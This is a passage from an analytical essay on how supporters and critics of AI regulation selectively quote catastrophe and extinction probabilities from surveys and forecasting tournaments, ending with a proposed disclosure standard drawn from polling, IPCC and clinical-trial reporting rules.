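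Yann LeCun comes closer to giving a figure. In October 2023 he put the risk at "considerably less than most other potential causes of human extinction". The website's editors note that he meant the risk without strong regulation, which is the relevant condition for a debate about regulation. But he added, "Because we have agency in this", so his low estimate assumes that people will act to keep AI safe. Forlini (2026) used an even stronger phrase in the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. A list of p(doom) values could easily record that as a probability of zero, which is not the same as having no concerns.

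Opponents are also safer arguing that the figures are meaningless than quoting the low ones. Someone who quotes a low figure accepts that the risk is measurable and above zero, and a supporter of regulation can then convert the figure into expected deaths. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive.

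### The forecasters' low figures

Writers can quote the 0.38% fairly in very little space. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reproduces a passage in which The Economist took two sentences to give the medians of both superforecasters and AI experts, for catastrophe as well as extinction.

Some sceptics in online debates have been less careful with the 2023 adversarial collaboration. They cite it as evidence that nearly all superforecasters are sceptics, and that they put the risk at about 0.12% even after hearing the best arguments for worrying. But the organisers recruited these participants because they were sceptical. The participants also gave a 30% chance of a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, so citing only the lower figure is selective.

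When the tournament's organisers asked superforecasters how to divide money among different risks, they usually gave AI the largest share, so even the 0.38% figure doesn't show that they consider AI unimportant.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which is behind both projects, has itself published an uneven comparison. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) begins by contrasting Dario Amodei's "25% chance of human extinction" within a few decades with experts' estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said that things could go "really, really badly". He was answering a question about his p(doom), which Axios explains as the chance that AI destroys humanity, so the institute had some basis for its reading. But he said he hated the term "p(doom)" and used a vaguer phrase in his answer.

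The contrast makes Amodei look more extreme than he may be, which suits his critics. It also gives supporters a more frightening quotation. Anyone who wants a small number can quote the 0.3%, but presenting it alone as "the experts' estimate" would be selective, because the 2% for 2050 is in the same sentence.

### "Only 5%"

When AI Impacts published its 2023 survey in January 2024, several news outlets presented the median of 5% as reassuring. Business Insider's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) reported the researchers' guesses as something a study "has found". IT Brew (2024) opened with "Phew, experts only offered an average estimate of 5%", though it then asked whether 5% is good or bad.

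| Outlet | What it reported | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | Almost 58% put the threat at "around 5%" | 58% gave an "extremely bad" outcome *at least* 5% |
| IT Brew | An "average estimate" of 5% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| IFLScience | A "mean prediction" of 5% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Washington Examiner | A majority gave 5% or more | 58% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5% |

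Business Insider's mistake is the most serious, because its article describes broad agreement on a low number when there was none. The 58% includes the 38% of respondents who gave at least 10%. Only the other 20% gave between 5% and 10%, so at most about a fifth of respondents can have meant "around 5%".

IFLScience included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in its description of the outcome, a phrase many outlets left out, but it called the median a mean, and the real mean was more than three times as high. IT Brew called the median an "average", which is more defensible because people sometimes use the word that way, but few readers would understand it to mean a median.

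A reader who remembers only "5%" and "AI researchers" may also conclude that 5% of researchers think AI could wipe out humanity. But 5% is the median probability that respondents gave, which means at least half of them gave 5% or more. The reader's conclusion would therefore understate the number of concerned researchers at least tenfold.

An outlet's politics don't seem to predict which version it prints. The Washington Examiner is a conservative newspaper and later published Hallas's article about Sacks, but its *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* reported that a majority gave at least 5%, which is more accurate and more alarming than "only 5%".

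These mistakes look like carelessness with statistics. None of the outlets was campaigning against a law in these articles, and Business Insider quoted Katja Grace on the researchers' "general belief in a non-minuscule risk", which works against the article's headline.

Scientific American gave the median correctly, with the full outcome, but under the headline "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". Nobody can know that a survey exaggerates a risk without knowing the risk, and the article's evidence is about bias in the questions and the sample. The subtitle is more cautious, with the wording "may have been biased". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some of them required people to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything. Tim van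 Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Both complaints are sensible, and Dietterich's refusal means that the survey is missing at least one critic's answers.

### "Only 3% of AI researchers worry"

Another low figure comes from the University College London (UCL) survey, in which about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Intelligibberish's headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, leaves out "greatest". The subtitle correctly states that hardly anyone ranks existential risk as their top concern. The article also reports that 78% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so readers who finish it can see that the headline is wrong. This example shows how easily the misreading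 arises, but because Intelligibberish is an obscure, anonymous website, it doesn't show how common the misreading is.

Karanam, writing for the UCL team, also overstates the result in her title, and offers it as a "clear corrective" to media hype.

In her table, only 1.4% of answers were about AI's use of energy and resources, and 1.3% were about the environment. A critic who dismisses extinction because of its 3% share would have even more reason to dismiss concerns about data centres. Opponents of regulation who treat a low share as a lack of concern would also have to dismiss the worry that AI progress will stall or pause, which made up only 1.0% of answers, less than a third of the share for existential risk. Only 1.4% of answers expressed no concern about AI at all.

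Critics can fairly cite the 3% figure to show that few AI researchers name extinction as their greatest worry, and to counter claims that the profession talks about little else.

### Critics who want more regulation

Many of the strongest critics of p(doom) focus on AI's present harms. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complains that "our public interest regulators no longer function", which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's position. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Quoting either critic as evidence against regulation would misrepresent them.

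Bode's opening sentence is also selective, though about a person rather than a probability. Bode writes that Coxon had worked at Anthropic "for all of four months", which is correct but leaves out the more than two years he had previously spent at OpenAI. Fortune's headline had made the opposite mistake by implying that he had spent three years at Anthropic.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against attacks on his character and credentials but rejects his warning. Marcus thinks there are many real risks and that "end-of-the-world fantasies" have made matters worse. By Marcus's own account, Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity *might* not be here in five years. In his headline, Marcus denies that AI will kill everyone, which Coxon hadn't predicted, and which even someone who puts the chance at 10% thinks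 is 90% likely not to happen.

Critics often quote high figures because they are easier to ridicule. Shendruk lists five people's estimates, two of them above 80%, and leaves out LeCun's. The omission wasn't selective, because his estimate would have supported her point that the numbers are "all over the place." She also reports that specialists in existential risk had the highest median of any group in the 2022 tournament, at 4.75%.

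In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes two estimates by the blogger Scott Alexander of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, one in five and one in three. Pinker, a psychologist who has long doubted such scenarios, jokes that these figures make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. However, traders in a betting market can collect their winnings if they are right about Rubio, while nobody could collect on a bet on extinction.

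The deadline is a bigger problem. Pinker writes that Alexander hasn't given dates, then points to 2027, about six weeks away, as the most likely year in *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. But in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills humanity in mid-2030, so 2027 must refer to an earlier step in the scenario. Attaching that year to the extinction estimate makes it look as if events are about to refute Alexander's view. Shendruk's change from "within the next decade" to "by 2030" has the same effect.

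### The case that no figure is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a much more careful argument than any of these. The two computer scientists argue that governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of extinction, though they don't object to making them as an academic exercise. They reason that a state that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so without relying on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would want to see the evidence before acting on it.

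They consider three ways to support a probability. One is to use a reference class, a set of similar past events, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

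Another way is to calculate the probability from a model of how the event happens. This works for asteroids, since astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a huge one occurs. With AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and what governments will do, and nobody has a tested model of either.

The only remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The top of that range is at least 100 times the bottom of the superforecasters' range, although both groups had spent months discussing the subject.

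Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, which people often treat as a reason for trust, can't show skill at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who judge different sets of events. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. F is better, but G's minimum matters only for the 1% of events whose true probability is below it. Under a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, F's average advantage is about *e*², where *e* is G's minimum of 0.01. That difference would be too small to distinguish from luck until they had made around 1/*e*⁴, or 100 million, forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion.

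These numbers are so large partly because F and G judge different events. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If all of those questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. On such questions F gains about 0.0025 points on average, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.05.

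Narayanan and Kapoor are too pessimistic when they call the overestimation of rare risks "empirically undetectable", because it is feasible to test forecasters on a thousand questions about risks such as bee stings and lightning. But their main objection still holds, because skill at forecasting those risks may not carry over to an event unlike anything that has happened before.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also push estimates up, because they impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. This penalty has little bearing on the tournament's published medians for 2100, which come mainly from answers with no reward for accuracy.

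Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, agrees with part of the criticism. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He added that the figures could be too high or too low.

### Every policy contains a guess

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace replies to this kind of criticism that governments are guessing about the future whether they decide to regulate or not.

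Suppose, for example, that a law would cost $100 billion and a government is willing to spend $1 million to save a life. The extinction of eight billion people would then count as a loss of $8 quadrillion, and the law would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 80,000. A minister who rejects the law as too expensive has implicitly guessed that the reduction would be smaller than that, even without naming a probability.

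Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such a low threshold proves their point. They compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it sensible to believe in God. The calculation also assumes that the law lowers the risk. They think restricting AI development would probably raise it, in which case the same calculation would be an equally strong argument against the law.

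One reader of their essay points out that a p(doom) doesn't measure how much a particular law would change the risk, which is what governments need to know. Someone who thinks extinction is 20% likely whatever governments do has no reason to support the law, but someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% has a strong reason to.

I think Grace is right that some guess is unavoidable, but this doesn't make a survey's 5% a good one. She concedes this, and would often rather see the figures prompt more careful analysis than have governments act on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. That is reasonable, but another reader asks why governments shouldn't also make sure their policies would help if the risk is high.

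### Do critics doubt all speculative claims equally?

Critics who reject catastrophe probabilities as speculation should be equally wary of speculation that supports their own side, and Narayanan and Kapoor are only partly consistent about this. They write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk, which is also a claim about the probability of an event with no reference class. They also say that people who trust any of the estimates should trust the superforecasters', which are lower.

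They openly defend some of this unevenness in a footnote, arguing that the "burden of evidence" falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. They therefore examine why forecasts may be too high but not why they may be too low. That is a fair rule about who has to justify a law, but a reader who misses the footnote could easily mistake the one-sided examination for evidence that the risk is small.

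These critics still accept forecasts of AI's technical milestones and economic effects, partly because such events happen often enough to test a forecaster's skill, and partly because policies such as preparing for economic disruption have lower stakes. Those reasons would excuse an opponent of regulation who cited a short-range growth forecast, but not one who cited a confident figure for the economy of 2050.

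Harford doubts that anyone can give a sensible p(doom), yet he reports AI systems' forecasts that the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 is under 5%. He introduces them with "for what it's worth" and doesn't hide the same systems' higher figure of 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause. He has a reason to prefer these forecasts, because the project covers smaller disasters that people can observe. But the figure for a billion deaths is no easier to check than Hubinger's.

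Shendruk dismisses p(doom) because it isn't based on data, and then uses the AI Incident Database to argue that harms are rising. The database records more than 1,600 incidents, but people have to notice and submit them, so part of the rise could come from better reporting. She admits that the data are "very imprecise". She seems only slightly inconsistent, because an imprecise count of real events is still better evidence than a guess about an event that has never happened.

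Opponents are more clearly inconsistent when they cite past doomsayers. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, a free-market case against a pause, Bailey (2023) argues that doomsayers "have a long track record of being wrong". This treats warnings about AI as part of a reference class, but Narayanan and Kapoor say no such class exists. An opponent can't consistently use both arguments, yet Shendruk quotes Narayanan and Kapoor and then observes that religions have been wrong about the end of the world "100% of the time".

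The record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Bailey cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. Those odds still left a 25% chance of survival, so the outcome was at most four times as likely if there was no danger as it was if Russell was right. Bailey also cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, which is a fairer example because people lived to see that it was wrong.

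Sacks has consistently doubted alarming forecasts. In 2025, when Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment as high as 20%, Sacks answered, "I don't think we're going to have 20% unemployment", as Struyk reported for CNN. Sacks was predicting that something won't happen in response to a warning that it *could*, as in Marcus's headline. A harder test of his consistency would be a speculative number in favour of building AI quickly, such as a forecast of enormous growth or the chance of losing a race with China. His doubts about unemployment and extinction don't show how he would treat such a number.

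### How the two sides compare

Supporters and critics both attribute survey respondents' answers to the whole profession, as in "half of AI researchers" and "only 3% of AI researchers." Both also quote one summary of the answers as if it were the only one, such as the share who gave at least 10% or a median described as an average. Both change deadlines too. Shortening Hubinger's ten-year deadline to 2030 makes the danger seem more urgent in a supporter's article and the forecaster seem less credible in a critic's.

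The researchers' 5% covered both extinction and disempowerment, so someone who writes "only a 5% chance of extinction" is probably overstating the chance they gave to extinction alone. Leaving out disempowerment makes a supporter's claim more frightening but an opponent's claim less reassuring.

Supporters of regulation more often make comparisons with planes and asteroids, which can make a guess seem like a measurement. Critics more often rank worries instead of giving a probability, or answer "this could happen" with "this won't happen". Some critics also treat the unreliability of the estimates as evidence that the risk is low, but unreliable estimates don't support that conclusion either.

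These examples can't show which side quotes selectively more often, and it isn't clear whether anyone has counted. A simple count of selective quotations would be misleading because supporters quote more figures, so they would probably look worse even if opponents were just as one-sided in choosing arguments. A useful study would randomly sample speeches, articles and testimony from both sides, record how many contain a probability, and check each probability against its source, ideally without the checkers knowing which side had quoted it.

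## Disclosure rules that would make selective quotation harder

Disclosure rules already require pollsters to publish most of the details missing from the quotations on both sides. But those rules apply to people who run surveys, and most of the selective quotations came from people who had only read about a survey.

### What pollsters have to publish

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research lists what members must publish with their results. They must say who paid for the survey, who ran it, how they recruited participants, whether they paid them, when they asked the questions and how many people completed the survey. They must also give the exact wording of each question and anything earlier in the questionnaire that might have influenced the answers. They should put all this where readers can find it without following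 several links. Members have 30 days after a request to supply some other details, including the figures needed to calculate a response rate.

AI Impacts published nearly everything on AAPOR's disclosure list for its 2023 survey, along with the anonymised answers. That didn't prevent selective quotation, partly because AAPOR doesn't require a mean or a median. A member could disclose every item on the list and still announce only the most striking of several correct figures, although AAPOR also asks, in a more general clause, for "a balanced and accurate portrayal" of the results.

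AAPOR also requires members to describe other people's research accurately when they cite it, and to correct factual distortions of their own data. If the distortion was public, the correction should appear in a venue as similar as possible to the one where the data first appeared. The code mentions distortions by sponsors, clients and research partners, but doesn't limit the duty to them. A survey team that followed this rule literally would have publicly corrected Max Tegmark's claim about "half of AI researchers".

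Organisations can also join AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, a free and voluntary scheme. Two committee members check two of an applicant's survey reports for the required disclosures, and the committee checks newer reports every two years. The committee doesn't judge the quality of the methods, so membership is evidence of a pollster's openness but not of its surveys' accuracy.

The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* has a similar list and requires full tables within two working days. One of its rules closely resembles the test for selective citation. If a client publishes part of a private poll and the unpublished findings "cast doubt on those that have been published", the polling company must release those findings too. Suppose a campaign group had privately commissioned the 2022 AI Impacts survey and published only the 10% median for losing control of AI.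 A polling company bound by this rule would have had to release the 5% median for AI advances in general.

That rule wouldn't have stopped Tegmark, who wasn't anyone's client and left out a figure that was already public. The British Polling Council's *Making A Complaint* says the Council doesn't handle complaints about how news organisations report polls, and refers people to press and broadcasting regulators. Research Live's *British Polling Council publishes journalists’ guide to opinion polls* reports that a House of Lords committee found "disturbing problems" in media coverage of voting polls. The Council responded partly with advice, and its *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023) covers question wording, "don't know" answers and the technical details to report.

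Some disclosure rules apply to publishers, but no comparable rule covers a campaigner giving a talk. The Australian Press Council tells editors to take reasonable steps to include a poll's sponsor, exact questions, population, sample and dates, or at least to take them into account. ABC News checks surveys against its own disclosure standards before using them (Langer, 2025, *ABC News' polling methodology and standards*).

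### Rules for stating a probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has to state how likely future events are, so its guidance fits this problem more closely than polling rules, which are designed for opinions. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells IPCC authors that when one finding depends on another, they should evaluate and report the certainty of each separately. It also encourages them to describe unlikely but very damaging outcomes, and to consider stating a risk both ways, because "a 10% chance of dying" sounds worse than "a 90% chance of surviving".

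IPCC authors should give a probability only when their confidence in the finding is high or very high. If scientists understand the process poorly or can't measure it, authors should instead describe how much evidence there is and how much experts agree. Extinction caused by AI would probably get "limited evidence, low agreement" and no percentage.

The guidance also defines words for probabilities, but these would hide most of the disagreement about AI. "Unlikely" means anything from 0 to 33%, which includes both the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI Impacts mean of 16.2%. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the system inconsistently. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* argues that the guidance often produces expert judgments that nobody else can replicate.

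Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has run many expert elicitations, in which researchers carefully question specialists about an uncertain quantity. His 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* warns that elicitation is not a low-cost, low-effort alternative to serious research. His slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, based partly on the paper, show how much a few follow-up questions can change an answer. Morgan asks a colleague for the longest time a drive to the airport could take. The colleague says 45 minutes, then remembers a trip that took 60, and settles on 65.

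Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who start with one number tend to stay too close to it. He also warns against using words such as "likely". When members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers differed by a factor of about 10,000.

Morgan advises choosing experts from every major school of thought, even if some are small, rather than seeking a representative sample as a pollster would. He prefers to show the range of their answers instead of combining them, because a combined figure may represent nobody's view. In the earlier example of ten invented experts, the mean was 16%, but none of them gave an answer near that.

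Morgan's first condition is that elicitation makes sense only if somebody has *predictive* expertise, and this is the hardest condition for catastrophe probabilities to meet. He is more doubtful that such expertise exists when the outcome depends on how people and societies behave, and whether AI causes a catastrophe depends heavily on what companies and governments do. His advice on method also comes more from experience than from experiments. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that recommendations on almost every choice of elicitation method have little empirical support.

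### Do reporting rules change what people write?

The best evidence on disclosure rules comes from medicine. Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist introduced in 1996 for reporting randomised trials. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, five of them by a statistically significant margin. For example, their articles were 1.81 times as likely to adequately describe how the researchers stopped staff from foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get.

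None of those evaluations was itself a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse checklists may also have stricter editors and better authors, which would produce the same pattern even if the checklist did nothing. Three members of the review team had led the development of CONSORT, though they acknowledge that reporting remained poor even in journals that endorsed it.

*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which authors revising papers for 46 journals used a website that randomly gave them either a customised checklist or only a tool for drawing a flow diagram. Among the 197 papers analysed, those in the checklist group reported 51% of the most important items, and the others reported 47%. The difference of four percentage points had a confidence interval from −2 to 10, so it could easily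 be chance. The researchers had hoped for a difference of 15 points, which this result almost rules out.

Authors may have ignored the checklist, and the researchers couldn't measure how many submitted it. About a quarter also made mistakes when choosing which special sections applied to their trial. A standard for catastrophe probabilities should therefore be short enough that people can tell which parts apply without using a website.

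In psychiatry, the completeness of trial abstracts rose from 38.4% to 45.4% after CONSORT published a checklist for abstracts, according to *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry*. But the later scores were almost identical in journals that endorsed CONSORT (45.9%) and those that didn't (45.4%). Authors may have adopted the checklist without being told to, or abstracts may have been improving anyway.

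A complete report can still mislead through what it emphasises. Medical researchers call this "spin", which Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, define as presenting neutral or negative results so that they seem favourable. They found it in 35 of 66 abstracts of allergy and immunology trials whose main result wasn't statistically significant. NEJM Clinician describes an audit of 72 similar trials from December 2006, which found spin in 58% of the abstracts' conclusions. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* put the share at 48% of 93 trials. These audits cover different fields, so they don't show a trend, but spin was still common long after CONSORT appeared.

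Asking authors to remove spin hasn't been an easy solution. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature* summarises a randomised trial by Ghannad, Yang and colleagues in which an editorial intervention aimed at abstracts' conclusions had no significant effect. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which peer reviewers missed spin in nearly 80% of cases, and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add some.

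Spin also affects expert readers. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment by Boutron and colleagues with 300 clinicians, many of whom had run or reviewed trials. Half read cancer trial abstracts that contained spin, and half read versions without it. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read the spin rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial, even though they thought the trials less rigorous. People who read only an abstract or press release about AI risk are probably at least as easy to influence.

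Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people's judgments worse. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jar close up. Advisers paid for the guesser's accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those who secretly earned more from high guesses suggested about $20. When the guessers knew about this incentive, the advisers suggested about $24. The guessers allowed for some of the bias, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than when they didn't know about the incentive.

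One explanation is that advisers felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. That is a reason not to rely on campaigners declaring their interests. A listener who hears "I run a campaign to pause AI" knows that the speaker may be biased, but not how far to discount a 16% risk estimate. It is much more useful to hear that the median was 5%.

### A minimum standard

The standard below combines these rules, and no organisation has adopted it. Under it, anyone who quotes a group's catastrophe probability would also give seven pieces of information.

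| What to give | Closest existing rule | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The event, in the question's own words | AAPOR: exact wording | "Extinction or disempowerment" becomes "extinction" |
| The deadline, or the fact that there was none | AAPOR: exact wording | A risk over a century sounds immediate |
| Any condition | Mastrandrea and colleagues: report conditional findings separately | "If progress is rapid" disappears |
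| Who answered, and how many of those invited | AAPOR: population, recruitment and numbers | A few respondents become "AI researchers" |
| When they answered | British Polling Council: dates of interviewing | Old guesses look new |
| The median, with the mean or the spread | Morgan: show the range of judgment | 5% or 16% appears to be the only result |
| One figure from a group chosen in a different way | Morgan: include all major perspectives | One group seems to speak for everyone |

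The last two requirements go further than the polling rules. The second figure would also address omissions that the same-source test misses, such as the lower estimates left out of the Sanders bill.

The second figure should come from people. AAPOR reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from human respondents, so a set of AI-generated forecasts shouldn't be presented as another group of experts.

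The standard supplements the same-source test but does not replace it. AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways, and a writer could give all seven details while still choosing the wording that got the highest answers. Supporters of regulation can avoid this problem by quoting the general wording, because adding the higher result for losing control would then strengthen their claim.

### Two claims rewritten

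The claim that half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of extinction could become:

> An October 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will eventually cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 16%, and 47% of them gave at least 10%. The survey went to 18,459 people, and 15% responded. In 2022, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI will cause extinction by 2100.

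"Eventually" shows that the question had no deadline. The second sentence gives a different time frame and leaves out disempowerment, so readers can see that the two groups answered slightly different questions. The claim is less dramatic than the original, but it still shows that serious concern is common among the researchers who replied.

An opponent who wants to write "superforecasters say 0.4%" could write:

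> In October 2022, superforecasters in a tournament gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and at least a quarter of them gave 0.12% or less. Of the 89 superforecasters who joined, about a fifth dropped out. The median of 29 AI experts in the same tournament was 3%, and at least a quarter of them gave 12% or more.

People volunteered for the tournament, so the number who joined and the share who dropped out are more informative than a response rate. Giving the spread of forecasts shows how much participants disagreed, which a reader couldn't tell from "0.4%" alone.

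### Who should do what

Survey authors can do the most with the least effort, because reporters copy from abstracts and press releases. For each version of a question about extinction, they could give the mean, the median and the shares of respondents above two thresholds in the abstract. They should use the full description of the event in headings, and check whether a share means "at least 10%" or "more than 10%". Some journals could enforce this. *AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements* is a template that authors paste at the end of a manuscript, and a similar template for the abstract would reach far more readers.

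Advocates should meet the whole standard, since they choose which number to use and usually have time to check it. They should take figures from the survey's own tables instead of another campaigner's slides, where "those surveyed" may already have been changed to "AI researchers". A campaign that repeats a figure for years has to replace it when newer results come out, even if the new figure is lower.

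Journalists have less time and often quote one person, so they have no median or response rate to report. It would be enough for them to keep the person's exact estimate, event, deadline and condition, give the date, and add a figure from a group. A report on Evan Hubinger's post could say that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. It could add that in a 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid. Headline writers could restore the missing deadline by adding "within a decade".

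A legislative committee can require details that a newspaper can only request. It could make any witness who cites a catastrophe probability submit the seven items in writing, and it could print them beside the testimony. If a bill's findings include a probability, the drafters could add the deadline and a second figure. When a decision depends on the probability, the committee could commission a formal elicitation from experts with opposing views. This would take much longer than asking each witness for a number at the end of a hearing, but the committee would also learn why the experts disagree.

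### Length, balance and false precision

The rewritten claims have 68 and 67 words, so each would take about half a minute to say. Either would fit in a four-minute speech but not in a headline. ESOMAR, an international association for market research, makes some allowance for limited space, and the Australian Press Council lets publications put a poll's details in a footnote or behind a link. Writers could do the same here with the number invited, the date, the mean and the second group. The event, the deadline and any condition should stay next to the probability, because readers need them to know what the probability refers to. The words "who responded" should stay there too, as should the median if the writer quotes a mean or a threshold share.

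Hardly anyone reads footnotes, and the evidence on spin suggests that even specialists form their opinions from the summary. But a detail in a footnote can be useful even if only a few critics read it. Sundin and others could correct the claim about half of AI researchers because AI Impacts had published the details. Few people probably saw their corrections, so disclosure in a footnote is better than nothing but much weaker than disclosure in the sentence itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether disclosure in the sentence works.

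Quoting a second figure could also create a false balance. If one group had a proven record of predicting such events, pairing its estimate with an uninformed group's would make the evidence look weaker than it is. No group has that record for extinction, so for now there is little reason to present any one estimate alone. Readers may still assume that the true probability is between the two figures, when both could be too high or too low. Explaining how each group was chosen helps a little, because readers can then consider whose judgment they trust.

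People could easily satisfy a rule requiring a second figure by choosing one that supports their side. A supporter of regulation who quotes the AI researchers' 5% might add the AI safety leaders' 25%, while an opponent who quotes the superforecasters' 0.38% might add the 0.1% from the 11 chosen sceptics. To prevent this, the rule should require a second figure that weakens the claim and doesn't come from a group whose members were recruited for their opinions or for work that depends on those opinions. A parliamentary library could go further and publish a short list of comparison figures each year, though people would then argue about which figures belong on it.

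The most serious objection is that these details could make a guess look like a measurement. A claim with a sample size, a mean and a date looks more scientific than "some researchers are worried". Under the IPCC's rules, nobody should give a percentage for extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for policy.

However, people will keep quoting these numbers. *Uncertainty*, a 1990 book by Morgan and Max Henrion, concludes that expert judgments may be seriously flawed but are "often the only game in town", as quoted in the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* adds that if experts don't explain how shaky their evidence is, decision-makers have to guess. A median of 0.38% looks much less precise when it is quoted alongside answers of 12% or more from the same tournament. Writers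 could also round 0.38% to 0.4% and add that nobody has tested forecasters on events like this.

The standard wouldn't require anyone to quote a probability. People who think the figures are worthless can argue about regulation without them, as Sanders did when he announced his ban on superintelligence and Sacks did when he dismissed Anthropic's warnings.
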